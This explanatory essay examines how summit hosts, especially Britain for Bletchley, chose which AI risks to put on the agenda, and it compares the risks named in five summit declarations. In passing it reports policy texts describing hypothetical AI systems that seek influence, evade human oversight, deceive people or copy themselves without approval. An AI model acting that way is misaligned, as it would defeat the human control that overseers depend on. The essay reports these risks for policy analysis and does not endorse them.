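# How convenors decide what counts as an AI safety risk

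## Who convenes AI safety discussions, and what is agenda-setting power?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. People have never agreed on which harms count. Some include job losses, biased decisions and disinformation, while others reserve the term for AI-assisted attacks or for AI systems that escape human control. Since 2023, a fairly small group of convenors has written the lists of risks that many others in the field work from. Convenors are governments, chairs and institutes that call others together and control the scope, the invitations or the first draft of what the group produces.

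### The summits and what grew out of them

The most visible convenors are the governments that host the international AI summits. The series has no founding treaty. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes an improvised sequence in which each host organises its own meeting and there is no fixed procedure for choosing the next host.

| Date | Place | Official name | Host |
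|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | Republic of Korea and United Kingdom |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | France, with India as co-chair |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | India AI Impact Summit | India |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland |

The Swiss environment minister, Albert Rösti, announced the dates of the Geneva AI summit in July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that a month later the government set the summit's strategic direction and put Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying it out, with close to 6 million francs to organise the summit.

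The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong with it. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and governments nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel that advises him. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

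AI institutes are state bodies that test advanced models or develop methods for testing them. Britain and the United States set up the first ones around the time of the Bletchley summit. By early 2025, the European AI Office and institutes or equivalent bodies from nine countries had formed a network that did not include China. Most of the founding members had "safety" in their names. Britain's institute has since replaced the word with "security", and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

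Company safety frameworks are documents in which an AI developer names the severe risks it tracks, the capability levels that trigger action and the safeguards it will then apply. At Seoul, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to present such frameworks by the Paris summit. ("Frontier AI" means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.)

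### Power over what comes up

Agenda-setting power is the ability to decide which issues a group considers. It differs from the ability to win an argument about an issue already under discussion. Political scientists began to distinguish the two during a long debate about American cities.

In 1961 Robert Dahl published a study of important decisions in New Haven, Connecticut. For each decision, he recorded who proposed the winning option, who vetoed a rival one and who lost, and he counted the successes. Different people prevailed on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. His critics replied that this method counts only the issues that reached a decision.

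For example, the residents' committee of an old block of flats might have to choose between mending the lift and repainting the lobby. Dahl's method would show quite accurately whose preference prevailed, but it would miss the damp walls in the basement flats, because the committee has never discussed them.

The committee's rules are one reason the damp might never come up. E. E. Schattschneider, in a 1960 book on American democracy, wrote that "organization is the mobilization of bias", meaning that any form of organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others. Suppose that only owners may put items on the agenda, and that tenants occupy all the basement flats. A rule that someone wrote years ago, perhaps to keep meetings short, is then enough to keep the damp off the agenda, even if nobody opposes spending money on it. The handbook chapter *E. E. Schattschneider* calls the struggle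 over which struggles get a hearing the "conflict of conflicts".

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz turned this into a theory of power in 1962. They argued that power has two faces. Dahl had studied the first, which shows in open decisions. The second shows when someone limits the agenda to issues that are safe for them, which Lukes (2012) describes as "deciding what gets decided". Bachrach and Baratz called the result nondecision-making. They argued that a demand can be blocked before anyone voices it, before it reaches the body that could act on it, or during implementation, after a formal victory. For example, the chair of the residents' committee can leave the damp off the agenda, refer it to a working party that never meets, or accept the tenants' motion and then not call a plumber.

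Issues may stay off the agenda without the chair doing anything. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) cites a study of a small town, called Springdale in the study, whose school administrators had real grievances. No one had ruled against them, but they kept quiet because they knew the town's rural values, its preference for laymen in leading posts and its custom of settling everything by unanimous vote. Summit delegates have much the same reasons to keep quiet when a declaration is meant to be acceptable to every government present.

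In *Power: A Radical View*, Steven Lukes (1974) treated even this account as incomplete and added a third dimension, the power to shape what people want so that no grievance forms in the first place. On this view, the basement tenants have come to think that basements are simply damp, so they do not complain, and an observer who looks for suppressed complaints finds none. Bachrach and Baratz held that nobody can then tell by observation whether the consensus is genuine. Lukes thinks indirect evidence is sometimes available, for example in how people behave when the pressure on them lifts. Such evidence is hard to find, especially for international meetings, because a ministry that has never thought of a risk leaves no record of the omission. Agendas, drafts and guest lists are much better evidence about agenda control than about the shaping of wants.

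Convenors can exercise agenda-setting power without doing anything wrong. Lukes first defined power as affecting people contrary to their interests, but decades later he called that definition a mistake, because the powerful can also serve other people's interests. Every agenda leaves something out, and a convenor that cuts a list of forty risks to five may be helping the participants.

### Framing

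The way an issue is framed when it reaches the agenda can settle most of the discussion that follows. Framing means presenting an issue so that some causes, harms and remedies stand out more than others. Entman's *Framing* (1993) gives the standard account, defining framing as "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". In this account, frames typically do up to four things: define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy.

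Suppose the chair excludes nothing, and the damp gets onto the committee's agenda as "ventilation in the basement flats". The problem is then stale air, the cause is tenants drying laundry indoors, the tenants are at fault, and the remedy is a leaflet about opening windows. Under the heading "leaking pipe", the owners would be responsible for the same damp, and the remedy would be a plumber.

Entman's main evidence is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the wording described lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the wording described deaths, only 22 percent chose the same certain option, now presented as 400 people dying. The effect is large, but the participants read only one version of the question,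 and nobody was there to contest it. Diplomats, by contrast, arrive with instructions and colleagues who have read the draft. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers.

### What a convenor controls

The host of an AI summit has six main levers.

- The event's name. "Safety", "Action" and "Impact" each tell a minister's office which official to send and what sort of announcement to bring. Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, notes that once a term is widely accepted, anyone who uses another risks losing credibility or not being understood.
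- The scope. For Seoul, the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* listed three priorities: safety, innovation and inclusivity. The French organisers added tracks on subjects such as the future of work and culture.
- The guest list. The British government invited 27 countries and the European Union to Bletchley's first day, and a smaller group to the leaders' session on the second. France expected more than 90 countries. Whoever picks the guests also picks who will be in the room to object.
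- The first draft. A risk that appears in the draft stays unless somebody objects to it. A risk missing from the draft needs a sponsor who is prepared to spend time and goodwill on getting it in.
- The commissioned science. Asking for a report on the safety of advanced AI yields a different body of evidence from asking for one on AI and employment, however honest the scientists are.
- The deliverables. These are the declarations, pledges and institutions that a summit exists to announce. They can reach past the host's own meeting: the company pledges made at Seoul fell due in Paris, under another government.

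Velasco and colleagues report that each host has chosen the guests and had the final say over topics and deliverables, and that the focus of each summit "has largely followed the host country's national priorities". They are well placed to know, since Bengio is a co-author and organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo. But they wrote before the Paris summit and were arguing for reforms that would share control of the agenda among several hosts. More importantly, having these powers does not mean that a host changed the outcome by using them.

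### Telling influence from coincidence

Lukes argues that attributing an outcome to power requires grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have acted differently, and a mechanism by which the power was exercised. His model is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally polluted air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. US Steel had built Gary, a one-company town, and for years the company's reputation alone kept the issue from arising. Its executives agreed that pollution was terrible but did nothing for or against a law.

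Crenson uses East Chicago to suggest what Gary might have done without US Steel. The comparison isn't perfect, since Gary also had a strong party organisation and East Chicago did not. Crenson then compared interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended to stay off the agenda where industry had a reputation for power.

The summits allow a rougher comparison of the same kind, because the host changes while the series goes on. A convenor has shaped a list of risks if three things are true:

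1. The list changed when the convenor changed.
2. The convenor controlled the step at which it changed.
3. No rival cause explains the change as well. The usual rivals are a powerful state, company lobbying, new evidence and an incident.

The main difficulty in showing a host's influence is ruling out other causes. Crenson compared 51 cities, but only four summits have taken place, and between any two of them the models improved and some governments changed, as did the host. The influence of powerful guests is especially hard to rule out. Bachrach and Baratz borrow a "rule of anticipated reactions" from the political theorist Carl Friedrich: if a president sends Congress only the bills that Congress will like, every bill may pass and the president may still have no power over Congress. Similarly, a host whose draft wins every signature may have trimmed it beforehand to suit the US or Chinese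 government.

Risks can also become prominent without a government putting them on a programme. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, coded 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading Swedish newspapers, the latest from October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. Academics wrote 31 of the pieces and politicians 14. The sample is small and from one country, and the findings are preliminary, but they are consistent with hosts picking up concerns that researchers have already made familiar.

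The test is strict and will miss some real influence. Lukes describes cases in which two actors each do enough to produce a result, so removing only one would not change it. If a host and a powerful state both wanted a risk off the list, the host would fail the test even though it would have succeeded alone. Missing some influence seems preferable to crediting hosts with every change that happened while they were hosting.

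Absences from a list of risks need more careful interpretation than changes to it. Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl's, objected that for every event there are infinitely many things that did not happen, and that an outside observer can always pick the ones that suit a theory. A risk may be missing from a declaration even though nobody kept it out, because nobody proposed it, another forum already deals with it, the drafters folded it into a broader phrase, or the evidence was thin at the time. Polsby accepted one way to choose among non-events, which is to look at outcomes that a significant number of the people involved wanted and did not get. For a list of risks, that means finding evidence that someone wanted the missing risk included, such as a delegation's proposal, a line in an earlier draft that later disappeared, or an entry in the previous summit's text. Without such evidence, the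 charge of exclusion is unproved but not refuted because, as Lukes replied to Polsby, the difficulty of showing that someone exercised power does not establish that nobody did.

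## How did the British government choose the risks for the first summit?

The British government changed its list of risks considerably while preparing for the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park. In June 2023 it proposed to discuss the risks of AI in general. By late September it had narrowed the list to two, misuse and loss of control, and in the five weeks before the summit it restored several others.

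### From "the risks of AI" to two of them

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023. According to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, participants would "consider the risks of AI, including frontier systems", wording that did not exclude any AI risk.

The government's interest in extreme risks was new. In March, ministers had said in a white paper that it was premature to regulate the large models behind chatbots. Then on 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined many scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, write that the three executives met Sunak that month, discussed existential risk and argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI.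 Ritchie and colleagues cite a single article from 2024 for this, and the June press release confirms only that a meeting took place. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had proposed a global AI summit in London, but its members wanted to discuss ethics and thought many of the hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality".

On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit, three of which named frontier AI. The summit would now deal with risks that the most powerful systems created or made significantly worse. The government gave one example, which was AI spreading information that could undermine biosecurity.

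The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) set out the two chosen risks three weeks later. Officials first defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, to anyone from a single person to the whole world, including psychological and economic harm. They then picked out the harms "most likely to be realised at the frontier" and named two kinds, misuse and loss of control. An example of misuse was someone using AI to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack. Loss of control could come from advanced systems that people would want to align with their values and intentions.

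Officials gave two main reasons for limiting the summit to these risks. First, much more powerful models might arrive soon, with capabilities that even their developers could not predict, so governments needed to talk urgently. Second, other forums were already dealing with the remaining risks. Officials left misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation to existing international processes (they mentioned the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process) and to each country's domestic policy, which in Britain meant the March white paper and "wider work across government".

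The domestic part of that second reason was weak. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law, pointing out that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes". Neither reason depends on how likely loss of control is, and officials gave no estimate of that likelihood.

The definition of frontier AI caused a separate argument. Officials wrote that they had built on definitions from civil society and companies, and critics suspected that the companies had contributed most. A British press release mentioned "frontier systems" and "frontier AI labs" on 7 June, so the term cannot date from 6 July, when Infosecurity Magazine says an OpenAI white paper introduced it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI later adopted the term for their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The British definition closely follows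 the Forum's, which covers only models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in July that "frontier model" was a moving target that left existing models out of regulation. But the British version covers models that "match or exceed" the best of the day, so it includes the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors.

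### Who did the work

Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, gave the most direct evidence about who made the choice. The Washington Post interviewed him for a report that also ran as ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). He said that Prime Minister Sunak himself had chosen to focus on existential risk, to avoid duplicating work in forums such as the G7. White was defending the summit, and the newspaper paraphrased him, but he gave the same reason as the September paper.

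Sunak's two representatives for the summit, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began negotiating with other governments and frontier AI companies in early September. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had met civil society groups at a roundtable the week before.

The expertise came largely from the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government had set it up earlier in the year as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million to help Britain adopt AI safely. Its focus shifted towards safety when Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had warned against a race to build ever more general AI, became its chair in June. It took its new name on 7 September. According to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), Clifford also became vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, to "unite the Taskforce's work with preparations for the Summit".

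Three of the board's seven members were intelligence or national security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Two were AI researchers, Bengio and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Centre. The others were Clifford and a senior doctor. This is roughly the board one would appoint to advise on misuse and loss of control, and nobody on it came from a union or a consumer group. Its membership doesn't show that it chose the risks, because the government may have picked advisers to suit a scope it already had in mind. The government's statement to Parliament doesn't include their advice.

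The other obvious possibility is that AI companies chose the two risks. Their chief executives had pressed for a summit, their definition of frontier AI resembled the government's, and industry leaders applauded the focus once it was public. This suggests that Sunak was listening to the companies, but it doesn't show that they picked the risks. Security officials had their own reasons to worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

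### Other harms return in October

Several people criticised the scope within hours of reading the September paper. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the scope could overlook many other important harms. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society at University College London, suggested prioritising electoral misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy instead. Allan Nixon, a former adviser to the Prime Minister, also thought the scope was too narrow.

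On 16 October the UK government published a programme with four roundtables on risk. They covered misuse, loss of control, unpredictable leaps in capability, and "the integration of frontier AI into society", which included election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. Three weeks earlier, officials had left bias to other forums. The timing suggests that they added it to the Bletchley programme as a concession to the critics, although the programme gives no reason.

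The background paper for delegates, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, was broader still. Published on 25 October, it deals with societal harms before misuse and loss of control, and discusses false information, disruption to the labour market and bias at some length. *Frontier AI* even suggests that discrimination by a model can be seen as an alignment problem, because the model is behaving in ways its developers did not intend. Bias would then be partly the same technical failure as loss of control.

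The paper was cautious about the two risks the summit was meant to focus on. It said that the systems of 2023 had only a limited effect on the danger from biological and chemical weapons, and that studies had not yet controlled for what people could find with an ordinary web search. It also described two ways people could lose control of AI. They might hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or works better, until taking them back becomes too difficult. Or AI systems might themselves act to gain influence, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. According to the paper, the systems of 2023 lacked that ability, and catastrophic loss of control was "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

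The discussion paper contains better evidence for bias than for loss of control. That doesn't necessarily count against the choice of scope, because a host can reasonably want to discuss a severe risk before there is strong evidence for it, especially if few other governments are discussing it. But the published version of the paper can't have been the basis for the choice, because it appeared a month later.

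Outside experts did contribute to the commissioned papers. Eight reviewers commented on the discussion paper, including Bengio and Christiano again and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, though the government stressed that the paper did not represent their views. For a companion study of future risks, the Government Office for Science (2023) consulted more than 50 experts between April and September. Some of their advice could have reached the people drafting the summit's scope. The office also worked within that scope, since it adopted what it called "the government's chosen definition" of frontier AI.

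The public consultation came too late to influence the scope much. Officials had promised that four workshops, with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade association techUK and the Royal Society, would "feed directly into the Summit planning". The first took place on 11 October, more than two weeks after officials had published the scope. The last was on 25 October, the day by which they hoped to finalise the wording of the summit declaration.

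By the end of the month there had been 24 events. In its summary of them, the UK government reported that participants broadly agreed with the chosen risks and added others, including deepfakes, financial crime, job losses, autonomous weapons and bias. It warned readers not to take any view in the summary as a consensus. The summary doesn't record who said what, so readers can't use it to check whether, for example, companies and charities wanted different things.

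### The guest list and China

Officials planned for about 100 participants, and about 150 came. They said they had limited the number to keep the discussion focused. Only six of the European Union's 27 members received invitations of their own.

China's invitation was the most contested. Ritchie and colleagues report that hawks in Sunak's Conservative Party opposed it, while his team felt that an agreement without China would mean far less. The team was also unsure whether China would accept. A Chinese delegation attended and endorsed the declaration, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances.

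In the September paper, officials wrote of combating misuse "by non-state actors", which left out surveillance and warfare by governments. At least one participant in the autumn consultation had raised autonomous weapons, so the omission meets Polsby's test that somebody wanted the missing item. It could be a case of Friedrich's anticipated reactions. The summit needed both China and the United States, which made state uses of AI awkward to discuss, and the host may have dropped the subject before any guest had to object. A more mundane explanation is that military AI already had its own summit, which the Netherlands and South Korea had held that February. The British hosts pointed to it when they noted military use as a further risk.

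Amid worries that industry would dominate, US Vice President Kamala Harris's office helped get civil society leaders invited to the summit, according to an anonymous source in the Washington Post report. The expected guests included Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, the AI researcher Deb Raji and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. No regulators attended, according to the law firm Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*.

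### The open letter, Harris's speech and the reply

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI not just tech bros* lists Amnesty International, Consumers International, the teachers' union NASUWT and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories.

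They objected to the choice of risks. In a passage that UNI Global Union reproduced, they called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems, when AI was already harming millions of people. They also objected to who had made the choice. They wrote that the companies building frontier AI were helping to shape the rules, while organisers had, in the words of Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected. Kate Bell of the TUC said AI was already deciding who gets hired and fired, and she wanted working people to be included in the discussions.

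In a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November, Harris accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could threaten humanity's existence, but she stretched the word "existential" to cover much more. If a faulty algorithm throws an older man off his health plan, she asked, is that not existential for him? The signatories had put "existential risks" in scare quotes, while Harris kept the summit's vocabulary and changed its meaning. Her approach was probably shrewder, given Entman's warning about rejecting established terms.

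The same usage appeared inside the summit that day. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the roundtable on society. The Washington Post had just quoted her saying that AI "is already causing problems in the present". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records her group's view that frontier AI poses "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

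The organisers mostly answered this kind of criticism with White's point about duplication. They also insisted they did not mean to minimise wider harms, and promised that Britain's new AI Safety Institute would examine bias and disinformation as well as extreme risks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended the focus by saying he did not want people to wait until "the eve of AGI" (AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence) before discussing its dangers.

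The argument about duplication is fairly convincing internationally. The G7 published a code of conduct for AI companies on the day of the open letter, although it was voluntary, and the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. But the duplication argument doesn't answer the second complaint. Even if other forums were the right place for bias and job losses, the signatories could still object that unions had no say in that decision.

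### From the draft to the signed text

Neither the letter nor the speech could have changed the declaration much, because governments had been negotiating it since at least mid-October. Sunak's advisers travelled to China, the EU and the United States to agree the wording, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*. Bloomberg obtained a draft dated 16 October. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, quote enough of the draft to compare it with the text that governments agreed on 1 November, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

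| Point | Draft of 16 October | Signed text |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of misuse and loss of control | "the most significant of these risks" | "substantial risks may arise" |
| What loss of control involves | AI systems may "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Where catastrophic harm would come from | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
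| The systems whose developers bear special responsibility | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |

The signed text kept both of the risks Britain had chosen, as well as the word "catastrophic". It dropped the claim that these two risks were more important than other risks from frontier AI, and it dropped the description of machines seeking power. It does not contain the word "dangerous".

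Disinformation may have been a late addition to the declaration. Milligan and Deutsch mention only cybersecurity and biotechnology as the draft's particular concerns, while the declaration also names disinformation. But they quote only parts of the draft, so disinformation could have been in a passage they left out, as could the declaration's paragraph on bias, privacy and fairness. Rashik Parmar, the head of the British computing society BCS, welcomed the inclusion of disinformation in ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, calling it "more pressing than speculation about existential risk".

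It is also unclear who asked for the softer wording. The European Commission probably didn't, because Milligan and Deutsch report that it wanted the text to cover misuse in cyberattacks and the loss of control over advanced systems. The White House was more interested in present harms, and the executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October dealt with bias and jobs as well as national security. The Americans therefore had a motive to widen the list, but not an obvious one to delete "dangerous". China, India and two dozen other governments also had a say, but neither Bloomberg nor Computing reports what they requested.

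The British hosts apparently still preferred their own wording. The UK government's press release announcing the declaration, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), included "potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities", the phrase the negotiators had taken out.

Delegates at the summit's roundtables did not agree on which risks should come first. Those discussing loss of control, led by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing", but many wanted governments to tackle present harms with the same urgency.

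## Which risks does each summit declaration name?

Governments have agreed five main texts at the four summits so far. The Bletchley Declaration came first, in November 2023. At Seoul, leaders agreed a short Declaration with an annex on cooperation in safety science, and a day later ministers from more countries signed a longer Ministerial Statement. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives both in full in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Paris text is the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi Declaration. None of the five is a treaty, so none is legally binding.

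Comparing the declarations on twelve risks is enough to show how they differ. The twelve include misuse and loss of control, which Britain chose for the first summit, at Bletchley, and several risks that critics wanted it to cover, such as bias and job losses. Others, such as environmental damage and child safety, hardly came up in the argument over Bletchley but are common in public debate about AI.

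### The coding rule and two hard cases

A risk counts as mentioned if the signatories name the harm or say that the thing it would damage needs attention. Praise for AI's benefits doesn't count. For example, the Bletchley signatories hoped that AI would help with the climate but wrote nothing about the electricity AI uses, so environmental harm doesn't count as mentioned.

A risk counts as tied to an action if the signatories also commit to a particular step against it, or point to a body, programme or document that exists to deal with it. The step may be voluntary, and it may apply to a group of risks if the text makes clear which risks are in the group. Urging or welcoming other people's efforts isn't enough. A promise that covers every risk isn't enough either, because the Seoul ministers' statement that it is "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks" would then put all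 twelve risks in the top category.

The rule is hardest to apply to Bletchley's list of broader harms. In the declaration's third paragraph, the signatories recognise that human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and several other matters need attention. They call all of these "critically important" and affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". They are less emphatic in the next paragraph, on frontier AI, where they say only that substantial risks "may arise".

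The Bletchley signatories don't commit to any specific action on the broader harms. They "welcome relevant international efforts" in other forums, which is the division of labour that British officials had proposed in September. Their only later promise that could apply is to cooperate on "the broad range of risks posed by AI", which covers every risk. For the frontier risks, the declaration sets an agenda of shared scientific study, national policies that include tools for safety testing, and a research network. It identifies these risks as misuse and problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and disinformation that frontier systems might amplify. So bias and privacy count as only mentioned at Bletchley, while cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and disinformation count as tied to an action.

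The other hard case is a phrase in the New Delhi Declaration. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They don't say which aspects. They could mean thieves and hackers attacking AI systems, people using AI to attack other computers, or AI helping people with weapons. The rest of the sentence refers to "security in AI systems", which suggests they mean attacks on AI systems, and those are not among the twelve risks.

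It seems better to treat the phrase as too vague to name any risk. If a generous reading counted it as a mention of cyberattack, the word "secure" in the Seoul and Paris texts would have to count too, and the row for cyberattack would show at least a mention in every column. Summaries can make the phrase look firmer than it is. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, quotes it as "potential security aspects remain important", but the official text says that understanding those aspects remains important.

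### The comparison

| Risk | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul leaders, May 2024 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Action | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Action | Absent | Action | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | Action | Absent | Action | Absent | Absent |
| Disinformation | Action | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
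| Bias | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
| Privacy | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
| Labour disruption | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Action | Action |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
| Environmental cost | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Action | Action |
| Unequal access | Mentioned | Mentioned | Action | Action | Action |
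| Child safety | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Military use | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some of these entries are close calls. The Paris entry for bias is based on two words, "gender equality", in a list of topics for global reflection. None of the five texts mentions job losses, so the entries for labour disruption are based on weaker evidence. The Bletchley signatories say that AI poses significant risks in areas of daily life, including employment, but they may have been thinking of unfair hiring software rather than unemployment. The labour entries for the Seoul ministers and for New Delhi are based mainly on the word "reskilling".

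The Seoul ministers also referred to "malicious adversarial attacks", but they meant attacks on AI models, so cyberattack is marked absent in their column. Another reader could reasonably change four or five entries in the table. The rows for weapons and loss of control would be the hardest to dispute, because each text either describes those risks or contains nothing like them.

Child safety and military use are absent from all five texts, but only the military omission shows signs of being deliberate. The Paris drafters added a footnote restricting the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", so they had considered military AI and decided to leave it out. The footnote adds that previous summits took the same approach. The statement nevertheless recommends reflection on humanitarian law, which is the law of armed conflict. The Bletchley and Seoul texts have no such sentence,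 though the Seoul texts refer repeatedly to models that are "commercially" or "publicly" available, which would exclude most military systems. No text has a comparable sign for child safety, so by Polsby's standard, the texts alone give no reason to think that anyone kept it out.

### Seoul: fewer risks, in more detail

The Seoul Declaration describes no severe risk. It mentions "the broad range of risks" and presents safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals. The leaders left the details to their ministers, who met the next day.

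The ministers at Seoul were much more precise than the governments at Bletchley, whose text used the word "biotechnology". The Seoul ministers wrote of a model's capability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. This adds chemical weapons, and "meaningfully" suggests a test, since a model that only repeats what is in a library book gives little help. The concern is with non-state actors, as in the British paper of September 2023. For governments, the ministers referred to existing law, including the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

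The Seoul ministers were also more specific than the Bletchley declaration about loss of control. Bletchley's "issues of control" could cover almost any malfunction. At Seoul, ministers described the risk as a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" and gave examples, which were getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and copying or adapting itself without human approval. A capability is something a model can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do when it has the chance. The distinction is useful because testers need different experiments for each. The Seoul wording is closer to the British draft of October 2023, which mentioned AI systems that might seek influence, than to the text that replaced it.

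The ministers' main promise was to identify thresholds, the points at which the risk from a model would be severe unless someone reduced it. This involves defining and measuring the dangerous capability, then considering factors such as the model's safeguards, its foreseeable misuses and the larger system it will be part of. The ministers planned to do this with companies, researchers and civil society.

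The documents from the Seoul summit differ on how much countries promised. The UK Government's press release from the last day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, says countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The Ministerial Statement records a weaker commitment, "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit. The Paris Statement notes the voluntary commitments launched at the earlier summits, which would include the company pledges made at Seoul, but it doesn't mention thresholds.

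Cyberattack, disinformation and bias appear as risks in the Bletchley text but not in the Seoul ministers' text. Their inclusion at Bletchley is fairly weak evidence that somebody wanted them there. The Seoul ministers may have seen no need to repeat the Bletchley list, since they began by acknowledging what Bletchley had achieved and offered weapons and the evasion of oversight as examples of what "could" be severe.

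### Paris: energy, work and access

The Paris Statement has six priorities. Three of the twelve risks are mentioned alongside something governments had set up or planned to set up.

- For unequal access, nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Chile, had founded a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator. Its tasks include narrowing digital divides and helping countries to build their own capacity.
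- For environmental cost, the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's use of energy, with the International Energy Agency.
- For labour disruption, they wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on the job market and to anticipate what it would mean for workplaces and training.

All three are mainly ways of learning more or sharing resources. An observatory can report that data centres are using too much electricity, but it can't make anyone use less. The Bletchley agenda also consisted largely of research and cooperation.

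The Paris signatories claimed to have discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time and in a multi-stakeholder format". It is doubtful that this was the first time at a summit, because nine months earlier the Seoul ministers had encouraged developers to consider their energy and resource consumption and to use low-power chips. They had also commended the co-chairs for their work on "sustainability and resilience". South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, said in the British press release that governments would share successful examples of such chips. The new element in Paris was a body to measure AI's energy use.

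The Paris text is also the only one that mentions any concentration of power. The signatories wanted to encourage innovation while "avoiding market concentration", which is the economic side of the problem. They did not mention that AI could help a government or a small group gain political power, and they gave no specific step for avoiding market concentration.

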